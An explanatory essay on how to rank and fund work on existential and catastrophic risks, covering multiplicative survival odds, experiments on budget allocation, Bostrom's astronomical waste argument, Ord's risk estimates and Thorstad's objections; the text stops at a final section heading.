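Adding up the good done on each problem doesn't work for risks that could destroy a civilisation. A civilisation that survives a plague gains little if a war destroys it the following year. If neither danger makes the other more or less likely, the chance of surviving both is the chance of surviving the plague multiplied by the chance of surviving the war. The goal of making that product as large as possible is a multiplicative objective.

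Multiplying the chances of survival favours work on the larger risk, sometimes by a surprising amount. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) give the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of surviving. Suppose the first is the plague and the second is the war. The chance of surviving both is 1.6 per cent. Raising the chance of surviving the plague from 4 to 9 per cent would raise the chance of surviving both to 3.6 per cent, while raising the chance of surviving the war from 40 to 80 per cent would raise it only to 3.2 per cent.

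Raising the chance of surviving the plague by five percentage points does more good here than raising the chance of surviving the war by forty. Progress on one disaster makes a difference only if people also survive the other, and they have a 40 per cent chance of surviving the war but only a 4 per cent chance of surviving the plague. The order of the two disasters doesn't affect this calculation.

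### Dividing a fixed budget

Elga and colleagues work out the best way to divide a budget among several independent risks of this kind. For each risk, s is the chance of surviving it without further spending. Its addressability, a, is how much each unit of money raises that chance. If v units go to the risk, the chance of surviving it becomes s + av, and the chance of surviving every risk is

(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ).

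The model assumes constant returns and a budget too small to remove any one risk completely.

An extra unit of money spent on a risk increases the overall chance of survival by a proportion a ÷ (s + av), or 1 ÷ (s/a + v). The next unit should therefore go to the risk with the lowest s/a + v. Before anyone has spent anything, this is just the ratio s/a, which Elga and colleagues call "complacency". A high ratio means that people will probably survive the risk anyway, or that money would barely reduce it.

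The best plan is to spend on the risk with the lowest ratio s/a until its s/a + v reaches the ratio of the next risk, then spend equally on both, and so on until the money runs out. If the total budget is T and k risks receive money, each of them gets T/k plus the average ratio of those k risks minus its own ratio, and the other risks get nothing.

For example, suppose the chance of surviving the plague is 0.4 and the chance of surviving the war is 0.5. Spending the whole budget of one unit on either danger would raise the chance of surviving it by 0.4. The ratios are 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1 for the plague and 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25 for the war. The first quarter of the budget should therefore go to the plague, and the rest should be split evenly between the two, so the plague gets 0.625 in total and the war gets 0.375.

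| Spending on plague and war | Chance of surviving plague | Chance of surviving war | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on either | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.4225 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

The plague is the larger risk and should get more of the money, but spending everything on it is worse than splitting the budget evenly. Adding the two chances instead of multiplying them would hide the difference between the four ways of spending the money, because the sum is 1.3 each time. Multiplication creates a kind of diminishing returns, even though each unit of money buys the same improvement, because the war becomes a more important obstacle to survival as the plague becomes less deadly.

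The larger risk shouldn't always get more of the budget. Suppose the plague is harder to reduce, so that spending the whole budget on it would raise the chance of surviving it by only 0.2. The plague's ratio rises to 2, while the war's stays at 1.25. The war should now get 0.875 of the budget, which gives a 0.361 chance of surviving both, compared with 0.30 if everything goes to the plague. A planner who followed the weakest-link rule, and looked only at the lower of the two chances, would spend 0.83 of the budget on the plague. That would bring each chance to about 0.57, but the chance of surviving both to only 0.32.

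These results require the risks to be independent, but two dangers can share a cause, such as a government that would mismanage both. In the extreme case, people would survive the war whenever they survived the plague. The chance of surviving both would then be 0.4, the lower of the two chances. Spending on the war alone would achieve nothing, and the weakest-link rule would be correct.

### How people divide such a budget

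Elga and colleagues also tested whether people divide money in this way. Participants imagined running an organisation with $100 million to spend on preventing three independent disasters. They saw the probability of each disaster and how much the full budget would reduce it, and had to minimise the chance that any of the three would happen. To cover a wide range of cases, the researchers listed 120 ways of dividing a budget among three risks, then generated random figures until they had one task for each division, to which that division was approximately the best answer. Each participant did six of the 120 tasks.

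In the first experiment, the 783 Americans who completed the tasks and passed an attention check divided the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which is zero when one risk gets everything and about 1.10 when each gets a third. The best allocations averaged 0.83, about the same as a split of 60, 35 and 5 per cent. The participants' allocations averaged 1.03, about the same as 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

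This comparison may exaggerate how evenly individuals divided the money. Elga and colleagues describe a bias in mean allocations, and averaging can make a division look more even. If a different third of participants gave everything to each disaster, the average would be an even split although nobody had divided the money.

Another result doesn't depend on evenness. Participants gave more to risks that money could easily reduce, as they should, but they responded too weakly to how likely people were to survive each risk without further spending. The researchers fitted a simple formula to their choices, with one weight for addressability (how easily money could reduce a risk) and another for the initial chance of survival. The participants' weights were 2.39 for addressability and 0.97 for survival, while the weights that best reproduced the optimal allocations were 2.98 and 3.63. By this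 measure, people gave addressability about four fifths of the weight they should have, and the chance of survival only about a quarter.

Participants may have been adding the chances of survival instead of multiplying them, but this explanation didn't fit their choices well, because they would have maximised the sum by spending everything on the most addressable risk.

The researchers then ran a second experiment to see whether a clearer presentation would help. One group of 797 people saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. Another group of 492 also saw the number by which the full budget would multiply that chance, which did much of the arithmetic for them. Neither group came closer to the best allocations. Their choices correlated strongly with those in the first experiment, at 0.83 and 0.90, and they gave even less weight to the initial chance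 of survival. The multiplier seems to have confused people, since 59 per cent of those recruited to that group failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the others.

Elga and colleagues also report that a statistical test found no difference between the mean allocations under the three presentations. That test is uninformative because the shares in every task add up to 100 per cent, so they average one third however people divide the money. The correlations are better evidence that the presentation made little difference.

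A poor allocation can do very little harm. In the example above, an even split lowers the chance of survival only from 0.4225 to 0.42. The harm is greater when one danger is far worse than the other. If the chances of surviving the plague and the war were 0.04 and 0.40, with the same addressability of 0.4, the best division would put 95 per cent of the effort into the plague and 5 per cent into the war, giving a 17.6 per cent chance of surviving both. An even split would give 14.4 per cent.

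To avoid such mistakes, Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time. They acknowledge that they tested members of the public rather than policymakers, and that constant returns are usually unrealistic.

### Evidence of the opposite bias

Other experiments suggest that people can also pay too much attention to the worst risk. Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022), in *The Worst-First Heuristic*, studied situations in which success requires two independent events. Suppose one has a 20 per cent chance and the other 40 per cent. Raising the 20 per cent to 35 or the 40 per cent to 70 gives the same 14 per cent chance of overall success, so a rational person would be indifferent. The researchers expected people to prefer the larger increase, but across nine experiments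 with 3,653 participants, people tended to prefer improving the less likely event.

In one experiment, participants could win a small sum if two requirements were both met, and could raise the chance that one of them would be met by repeatedly typing "ab". They agreed to do this 59 per cent of the time when it would raise the lower chance and 49 per cent when it would raise the higher one, though the overall benefit was the same. Participants still preferred to raise the lower chance in another experiment where raising the higher one gave better overall odds, and in a third where they could see the overall odds.

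A small experiment with 67 managers produced a stronger result. The managers read about a company that needed to finish both the sensors and the navigation software for a self-driving car. When they could improve only one component's chances of being ready, 87 per cent chose the one that was less likely to be ready, although the two options were equally good.

Many participants in these experiments failed the attention and comprehension checks. In most of the studies, the bias was stronger among those who passed, so carelessness is unlikely to explain it. Some of the less attentive people tended to make the opposite choice, perhaps because they simply chose the bigger percentage increase.

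The two sets of findings seem to conflict, but the tasks were different. Elga and colleagues asked people to divide a budget, which may have encouraged them to give something to everything. Lewis and colleagues mostly asked about improving one chance at a time. The typing experiments also used less extreme chances, with the lower between 10 and 30 per cent and the higher between 40 and 60. Elga's tasks allowed chances of survival as low as 1 per cent, where the best response can be extreme. People may favour the worst risk by a moderate amount whatever the numbers, which would be too much when the risks are similar and too little when one is far worse. Lewis and colleagues suggest testing more extreme cases, which would help to settle this.

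A strong feeling that the worst danger must come first, or that every danger deserves a share, is weak evidence about how to divide a budget. Lewis and colleagues warn that policymakers who focus on the most severe threat to humanity may neglect a less severe one that is easier to reduce.

### When every risk is small

The plague and war examples use very low chances of survival, as do many of the tasks in Elga's experiments. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, Vasco Grilo pointed out that one sample task involved disasters with probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 per cent, which leave less than a one in a thousand chance of surviving all three. Grilo thinks that humanity's real chance of surviving the near future is close to 100 per cent, and that adding up the reductions in each risk is accurate enough when survival is that likely.

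Elga agreed that the effect is modest when every risk is below about 10 per cent, and gave a calculation that shows why. Suppose the chances of surviving two dangers are s₁ and s₂. Raising s₁ by a small amount x increases the chance of surviving both by x × s₂, while raising s₂ by x increases it by x × s₁. Work on the first danger therefore does s₂ ÷ s₁ times as much good as an equal improvement on the second. If the survival chances are 90 and 99 per cent, a small improvement to the lower one does 10 per cent more good than an equal improvement to the higher one. This advantage rises to about 24 per cent if the lower chance is 80 per cent, and to 98 per cent if it is 50 per cent.

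So multiplication strongly favours the largest risk only if that risk is very large. Someone who thinks a danger has a 50 per cent chance of destroying civilisation should count each percentage point of progress on it nearly twice as heavily as a point on a 1 per cent risk. At Ord's guess of a 1 in 1,000 risk from nuclear war over a century, the adjustment is negligible. When the risks are 10 and 1 per cent, the smaller one is the better target if a dollar lowers it by more than 1.1 times as many percentage points as it would lower the larger one.

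But large risks may also be easier to reduce by a percentage point, because there is more risk to remove. Suppose a programme could halve either a 10 per cent risk or a 1 per cent risk for the same money. Halving the larger risk would raise the chance of surviving both by 4.95 percentage points, and halving the smaller one would raise it by 0.45, an 11-fold difference. A factor of 10 comes from removing five points of risk instead of half a point, and the remaining factor of 1.1 comes from multiplying the two chances of survival.

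An assumption of this kind, combined with diminishing returns, can support the proposal in *Critical Review of The Precipice* that effort should be proportional to the size of each risk. But this is an assumption about tractability, and it needs evidence in each case. For example, nobody knows how to halve the risk from a supervolcano with the effort it would take to halve the risk from a laboratory accident.

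### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Multiplying chances of survival is appropriate only for disasters that end everything. Many serious catastrophes would leave people alive but poorer, and one such danger can make preventing another more valuable. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) measure the value of preventing a disaster by the largest share of consumption a society would give up, now and in the future, to prevent it.

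In a simplified example, two disasters are certain to happen at a known future date unless someone prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Society would give up 33 per cent of its consumption to prevent one disaster if it were the only one, and 40 per cent if the other were still going to happen. The second figure is higher because preventing one of the two would raise future consumption from a quarter of its normal level to a half, and the economists assume that extra consumption matters more to people who have less.

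This reverses the result for extinction. If a separate danger has a 50 per cent chance of killing everybody first, the value of preventing a later disaster falls by half, because there may be nobody left to benefit. So whether a worse problem makes a lesser one less worth solving depends partly on whether the worse one leaves survivors. A limited nuclear war would leave many of the river blindness doctor's patients alive and still in need of treatment.

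Martin and Pindyck also show why a society might leave some disasters alone even if each is worth preventing on its own. In their example, society would give up 40 per cent of its consumption to prevent either of two disasters alone, but only 60 per cent to prevent both, because each sacrifice makes the next one more painful. If preventing each disaster costs 35 per cent, society does best to prevent only one.

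They argue that preventing the most serious catastrophe first and then considering the rest can lead to the wrong choice. In their example with three catastrophes, preventing the first is best if society can prevent only one. Preventing all three is better still, but the best policy is to prevent only the second and third. Large projects are paid for from the same income, so the best combination need not include the best single project. This matters only when the costs are a large share of the economy, which they would not be for a programme the size of smallpox eradication or a donor with $1,000.

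### Whether nothing else matters if the worst happens

People who want to concentrate on preventing extinction sometimes say that nothing else matters if the worst happens. This is nearly true of the period after an extinction, when no patient can enjoy her sight and no child can use a school. But people have to choose what to work on before they know whether extinction will happen, and they may achieve a good deal before it does.

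Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a catastrophe will kill everyone on a particular date. A health programme would do 100 units of good, 40 before that date and 60 after it if people survive. The first 40 units keep their full value. There is an 80 per cent chance of getting the other 60, so they are worth 48 in expectation. The programme is therefore worth 88 units, 12 per cent less than it would be without the risk of catastrophe. It would be worth nothing only if the catastrophe were certain and happened before the programme did any good.

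Nobody knows when a catastrophe will happen, so it may be more realistic to spread the risk over time, as in the smallpox example. The table does this for a 20 per cent chance of extinction over a century, with the same risk each year.

| Years until the benefit arrives | Share of its value that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% |
| 15 | 97% |
| 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 80% |
| 500 | 33% |

The last row assumes that the risk stays the same in later centuries. At this level of risk, the years of sight that a river blindness programme protects while it runs keep almost all their value.

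The risk doesn't change the ranking of two lesser projects whose benefits arrive at the same time, because it reduces both benefits by the same proportion. It can change the ranking when the timing differs. In the example with a fixed date, 100 units of good after the danger are worth 80, so a project that does 85 units beforehand is better. A high risk that nobody can reduce therefore strengthens the case for relieving present suffering. If extinction in 50 years were certain, people could do good only before then.

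Usually, though, people can reduce the risk, and the saying may be an exaggerated way of claiming that doing so would do the most good. That has to be calculated separately. If the world would enjoy 1,000 units of good after the danger had passed, lowering the risk from 20 to 19 per cent would be worth 10 units. A project that added 15 units to that later period would be worth 12, because there is an 80 per cent chance that the catastrophe won't happen. A project that added 15 units before the danger arrived would be worth the full 15. Either project would do more good than lowering the risk by one percentage point.

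If a million units of later good were at stake instead, the same reduction in risk would be worth 10,000 units, while the two smaller projects would still be worth 12 and 15. A person who could do any one of the three with the same effort would then do far more good by lowering the risk.

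## The case for ranking problems by their contribution to the worst outcome

Whether lowering the risk of extinction does more good than anything else depends on how much good would follow if humanity survived. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) supposes that the local cluster of galaxies contains 10^13 stars and that each could support 10^10 people. The cluster could then hold 10^23 people at once, and each second of delay in settling it would mean losing more than 10^13 potential lives.

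Bostrom concludes from this that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to change the date of settlement by more than a few decades. If a billion good years are at stake, raising the chance of getting them by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay. He therefore says that reducing existential risk should be utilitarians' "priority number one, two, three and four".

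The case for concentrating on the worst outcome can be set out as follows:

1. Far more value is at stake in the worst outcome than in anything else.
2. People can change the probability of that outcome.
3. Effort should go where it does the most expected good.
4. Other work matters mainly through its effect on that probability.
5. Therefore people should rank problems by how far work on each would lower the probability of the worst outcome.

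The fourth premise fails if the futures that avoid catastrophe differ greatly in value. The first premise depends on whether it is a loss when possible people never exist. Bostrom considers utilitarians who care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. For them, sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from the life of each of the six billion people then alive, a loss he puts "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. He advises them to treat existential risk as very important but not as overriding everything else, and to choose their work partly by what they are best placed to do, which could allow the river blindness doctor to stay in her current work.

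Bostrom adds that if people alive today have even a 1 per cent chance of living to enjoy a settled galaxy, extinction might deprive them of far more than 40 years of life each. But slow technological progress could also deprive them of that future, because they would die of old age first. These utilitarians would therefore have to balance safety against speed.

Bostrom's maxipok rule, to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, turns the conclusion into practical advice. As Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes it, the rule applies to people who are "pursuing the impartial good", and Bostrom offers it only as a rule of thumb. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* argues that it therefore makes no sense to call the rule false, and that critics should ask how often it gives good answers compared with other simple rules. That defence is fair, but it also limits what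 the rule can prove, because someone can accept the rule and still show that her own case is an exception.

### Comparing risks by what they contribute

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, and gave a figure for each source of risk. The table shows some of his guesses, as 80,000 Hours reports them. The last column shows the share of effort each risk would receive if effort were divided among all the risks on his list in proportion to their probability.

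| Source of risk | Ord's guess for the next 100 years | Proportional share of effort |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with aims their makers did not intend | 1 in 10 | 53% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 18% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0005% |

Ord recommends proportional shares when the risks are equally tractable, or when nobody knows which is more tractable. He credits the idea to Cotton-Barratt, who had only conjectured a similar rule for problems of unknown difficulty. Proportional shares are best if returns are logarithmic and each doubling of effort removes the same fraction of every risk.

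People also usually know something about how tractable a problem is. Biologists understand how germs spread and which equipment blocks them, while nobody has a precise account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold. The sizes of the risks change too. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised the risk of nuclear war.

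By these figures, the man questioning the doctor has also chosen a lesser problem. Nuclear war contributes a hundredth as much to the total as AI does, so someone could likewise ask him why he isn't working on AI.

A problem can contribute to the worst outcome indirectly. An existential risk factor raises the probability of existential catastrophe without itself being a likely cause of one. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 interview, Ord imagines a button that would rule out war between great powers for a century. He guesses that pressing it would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. A tenth of his 1 in 6 estimate for total existential risk is 1 in 60, about 17 times his figure for nuclear war and more than 16,000 times his figure for asteroids. Ord observes that people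 who worry about extinction tend to admire someone who tracks asteroids and overlook someone who tries to calm relations between China and the United States, though judging by his estimates, the second person probably deserves more admiration.

However, the button measures only the size of a factor, not how much a diplomat could change it. Ord himself calls the idea of such factors dangerous. Almost anything worthwhile, such as better education, might make a catastrophe slightly less likely, so people could continue popular, well-funded work and describe it as preventing extinction. He also points out that when a factor is so large that nearly everything affects it, one person's contribution to it will be very small.

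A lesser problem contributes most indirectly when it makes one of the largest risks worse, so estimating its contribution requires tracing how it would happen. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change, which would make extinction from a natural pandemic ten times as likely. Ord puts that pandemic risk at 1 in 10,000, so climate change would add less than 1 in 20,000 to the total risk. But if political strain from ordinary warming raised the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth, it would add about 1.3 percentage points. Ord thinks such an effect is possible, though his overall guess for climate change as a risk factor is between 0.1 and 1 per cent.

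The same reasoning could bring river blindness back into the ranking, but only through a doubtful indirect effect. Suppose the doctor's programme made great-power war less likely by a millionth of its present probability. Total risk would fall by about 1.7 millionths of a percentage point, which at Bostrom's valuation is worth 170 million lives, far more than the sight she protects. Nobody could detect an effect that small, or rule out an equal one in the opposite direction. When the stakes are this high, a ranking by contribution can depend on guesses that no evidence could correct.

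### Suffering, and choices without probabilities

Comparing risks by probability alone assumes that the catastrophes are about equally bad. *Total existential risk* defends this assumption for most cases, because permanent collapse and extinction are both far worse than humanity achieving its potential, and the difference between them is small by comparison. It makes an exception for "hellish" catastrophes, which would create astronomical suffering as well as destroying that potential.

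Tobias Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) argues for a version of the case centred on s-risks. This version can lead to different work. Suppose that if humanity survives, a good future is 80 times as likely as a hellish one. Someone who thinks the hellish future is more than 80 times as bad as the good one is good would expect no benefit from preventing extinction until the odds of a hellish future had fallen. Someone who thinks the hellish future is only as bad as the good one is good would still want to prevent extinction, and would prioritise s-risks only where they were much easier to reduce. Supporters of the two versions can therefore agree on the probabilities but disagree about whether a programme to save humanity helps at all.

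Both versions use expected value, which requires probabilities, and for many catastrophes nobody has reliable ones. People can choose without probabilities by using maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Before the first nuclear test, for example, scientists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to 80,000 Hours, they judged this unlikely enough to proceed. Someone using maximin would have ignored their estimate and cancelled the test, if cancelling it ruled out any disaster that bad.

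That condition is hard to satisfy. Another country might have carried out the test instead, and an asteroid could have struck in any case. Since extinction is possible whatever anyone does, every option has the same worst result and maximin can't choose between them. The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it suited only unusual situations, in which people can't estimate the probabilities and one option guarantees them something acceptable. The doctor has no such guarantee, because a nuclear war could happen whether she treats villagers or lobbies for disarmament. Maximin is more useful for deciding whether to create a new danger than for choosing which existing danger to work on.

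### Whether solving the worst problem would solve the rest

80,000 Hours holds that survival keeps open the chance of solving other problems. Some people who worry about AI go further and argue that solving the worst problem would supply the means to solve the lesser ones, but that solving the lesser ones would not solve the worst. A very powerful AI system that reliably did what people wanted could cure diseases, and it would not discriminate against job applicants. But correcting a biased hiring program today would not stop a later system from killing everybody.

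Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, has complained that "modern small issues that obviously wouldn't kill everyone" derailed efforts to prevent that outcome. Someone could make this complaint about lost effort and still believe that the small issues do real harm.

It is doubtful that solutions to the lesser problems would follow. People who survive won't necessarily use the time well. River blindness already has a remedy, and people still go untreated because donors and governments have other priorities. A powerful AI system might not change those priorities, especially if it served a small group that had never cared about the villages. The argument succeeds only if "what people wanted" includes the wishes of the people whom the lesser problems harm, and ensuring that those wishes are included is a further problem.

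Waiting also lets people come to harm, even if the claim is true. Suppose that AI eliminates river blindness in 30 years. A woman who loses her sight next year will be blind for almost three decades, or die before the cure arrives. People can postpone work on a problem without loss only if the later solution also repairs the harm done in the meantime.

The other half of the argument, that solving lesser problems would not solve the worst, is more convincing. Ending river blindness would not prevent nuclear war, and people could still build an uncontrollable AI system even if every hiring program were fair. But work on a lesser problem can help with the worst one. A regulator that learns to inspect hiring software may be better prepared to inspect more dangerous systems, and some measures, such as halting the development of more powerful systems, would address both problems. So the asymmetry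 is a reason to make sure somebody works on the worst problem, but it doesn't show that everybody else can safely leave the lesser ones until the worst is solved.

### How much of the future one century's work can save

Bostrom valued a tiny reduction in risk by multiplying it by 10^16 future lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this calculation concerns cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time during the next billion years. People today mainly influence the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few.

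A billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the existential risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million. Many people who emphasise existential risk put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, roughly 100,000 times higher. If the risk stayed at that level, nearly all of the 10^16 lives would be lost to later catastrophes, whatever anyone did now.

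In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses a simple model from Ord to calculate the value of reducing this century's extinction risk. Every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Surviving this century is then worth v ÷ r, including the value of the century itself. At a risk of 20 per cent, that is the value of five centuries on average. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f lowers it by f × r, so the gain is f × r × v ÷ r, or f × v.

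The risk cancels out, so halving it gains the same amount whether it is high or low. Halving a 20 per cent risk gains 0.1 × 5 centuries of value and halving a 2 per cent risk gains 0.01 × 50, both of which equal half a century. Removing this century's risk completely gains only one century of value.

Later centuries might be better than this one, because more people could live longer and happier lives. Thorstad allows for this by making the nth century, counting this one as the first, either n or n² times as valuable as this one. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in multiples of the present century's value.

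| Risk in every century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |

Growth makes prevention much more valuable when the danger is low, but adds much less to its value when the danger is high. This is awkward for people who say both that humanity is in great danger and that reducing the danger has astronomical value. If the risk is high in every century, there is less future to save, even though a high risk this century seems to make their case more urgent.

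Thorstad shows the practical effect on a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its existing level, and used three models to estimate that risk. They assumed that, without a catastrophe, ten billion people would be alive at any time for the next million years, so 10^16 years of life were at stake. Thorstad first assumes a 20 per cent risk of extinction from all causes in each century, then also assumes the money lowers biological risk only in the present century.

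| Lowest cost per year of life saved | Original estimate | With 20% total risk | Also limited to this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $0.125 | $50 | $250 |
| Model 2 | $31 | $12,500 | about $60,000 |
| Model 3 | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |

He compares these costs with about $100 per year of life for the best global health charities. All three original estimates are below that figure, but after both corrections none is. If the total risk is only 1 per cent, the first correction barely changes models 2 and 3, but the second still raises their lowest costs to $3,000 and $1,800.

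One reply is that a gain can be excellent without being astronomical. Suppose that 10 billion people live in each century. In the simple model, cutting a 20 per cent risk to 19 per cent gains a twentieth of a century, equivalent to about 500 million lives of a hundred years. 80,000 Hours considers it plausible that $100 billion would reduce the risk by one percentage point. Each life would then cost $200, compared with roughly $5,000 to save a life with malaria nets. Greg Lewis's more cautious estimate implies a cost of about $60,000 per life, which would make nets the better buy. If the stakes are not astronomical, the ranking depends on how cheaply people can reduce the risk.

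A more ambitious reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level, which would make the stakes astronomical again. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that technology gives a civilisation the power to destroy itself before it has learned restraint, and that civilisations that survive this stage become safe. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century for a while, then drops permanently to 0.01 per cent. The next table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by one percentage point.

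| How long the 20% risk lasts | Gain, in centuries of present value |
|---|---|
| This century only | 100 |
| 5 centuries | 41 |
| 20 centuries | 1.5 |
| Forever | 0.05 |

The hypothesis can therefore multiply the value of prevention by 2,000, but only if humanity soon becomes almost completely safe. Humanity's past gives some reason to think a low risk is possible. Ord notes in his interview that *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers carried a 1 per cent risk per century, the chance of lasting that long would be about 1 in 500 million, so the natural risk is probably much lower. Danger on the present scale is recent and mostly caused by people, who might learn to control it.

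It is a much bolder claim that they will do so and keep doing so for thousands of centuries, and Thorstad considers it poorly supported. New technologies may keep bringing new dangers, and the record of surviving asteroids is weak evidence about them. But supporters don't need to be certain. If the most favourable row of the table has a 10 per cent chance of being right, it adds ten centuries to the expected gain, which is still 200 times the gain if the danger never falls. The case for astronomical value then depends on an uncertain scenario, because so much would be at stake if it were true.

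### Tiny chances of vast gains

Suppose a project costing $1 million has a one in a trillion chance of securing 10^16 future lives. Its expected value is 10,000 lives, while the same money would save about 200 people from malaria. Maximising expected value favours the project, although it would almost certainly achieve nothing and the 200 people would die. Philosophers call the willingness to follow such reasoning, however small the probability, "fanaticism". Thorstad mentions Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith among those who have argued against it. One proposal is to ignore probabilities below some threshold.

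Ignoring risks below some threshold also creates problems. If a thousand independent dangers each had a one in a million chance of killing everyone, someone who ignored each of them would be ignoring a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000. Small reductions in risk add up too. If ten million people each lowered the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, the total reduction would be a tenth of a percentage point, though each person could say that her own effect was negligible.

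Supporters can also reply that the risks they worry about are not tiny if Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, or even a hundredth of it, is right. This answers the charge that they are preoccupied with fantasies, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about fanaticism, because a $1 million donation changes even a large risk by a very small amount.

A better reason to distrust the one-in-a-trillion project is that nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from a one-in-a-quadrillion chance. If the second figure is correct, the project saves 10 lives in expectation and malaria nets are 20 times better. People can make the number of lives at stake in these calculations as large as they like, and the probability is often little more than a guess. Multiplying a small chance by a large loss is much more reasonable when there is evidence about the probability, as there is for asteroids.

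### What it costs to lower the risk

Asteroids are also the best example of a tractable existential risk. Telescopes can find the large ones, and astronomers can calculate where they will go. Thorstad cites an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that early work to detect dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents per expected life saved. That figure counts future generations, so his objections about later risks apply to it too. Still, the work clearly reduced uncertainty about a real danger.

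There is no such method for other risks. Ord worries that trying to prevent a supervolcanic eruption might cause one. The natural risk is so low that even a small chance of a mistake could outweigh the benefit. Much of the work on nuclear weapons and AI involves persuading governments or companies to act, and its results are hard to measure.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, propose measures for the United States that include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, monitoring waste water for new germs, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They expect the measures together to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut at least 0.1 percentage points from the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least five billion people. To make this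 reduction plausible, they ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds that fit everything known about ours, and to consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them.

Their argument does not depend on future generations. If a global catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of Americans, lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and the Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million per life. At that price the lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive.

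The least well-supported number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. The measures would fail the test if they lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 points, and researchers cannot determine the true reduction from past catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate. Their starting estimate of the danger also assumes that a full-scale nuclear war would kill at least five billion people, which some climate researchers would dispute.

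Measures that pass this test are worth funding, but aren't necessarily the best use of money. If they cost $400 billion and save five million people worldwide in expectation, each life costs $80,000. That is a good price for a government that will pay $7 million to prevent a death on the road, but not for a donor who could save a life with malaria nets for $5,000. Counting future generations could reverse the donor's ranking, but the disputes about the time of perils and tiny probabilities would then apply again.

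Shulman and Thornley nevertheless advise people who care about the distant future to ask governments only for what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports, plus measures such as refuges to help civilisation recover, to the extent that present citizens want to fund them for their descendants' sake. A policy that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important could require large cuts to pensions, medical care and the arts for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it. Shulman and Thornley believe the moderate policy would reduce existential risk almost as much, because governments have left so many cheap measures undone.

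Organisations that depend on willing supporters can concentrate on one problem more than governments. 80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would focus its new work on helping the arrival of human-level AI go well, while keeping its older articles on other problems available. A small organisation has good reason to specialise when it is expert in one field and others cover the rest. Coefficient Giving, which has far more money, divides it between global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks.

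## Whether improvements short of preventing catastrophe can matter as much

The case for ranking problems by their contribution to the worst outcome assumes that other work matters mainly by changing how likely that outcome is. Someone can care about the distant future as much as Bostrom does and still reject this assumption. If people survive for a billion years under institutions that serve them slightly badly, better institutions at the start could have improved every one of those years without changing the chance of extinction.

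In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), Beckstead agreed with Bostrom that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important. But he thought Bostrom's argument gave no strong evidence that reducing existential risk is the best way to increase it. The philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi develop this objection in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They argue that reducing existential risk should not be the only priority even for people who accept strong longtermism, the view that the most important decisions made today matter most for their effects on the long-term future.

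### Existential impact and trajectory impact

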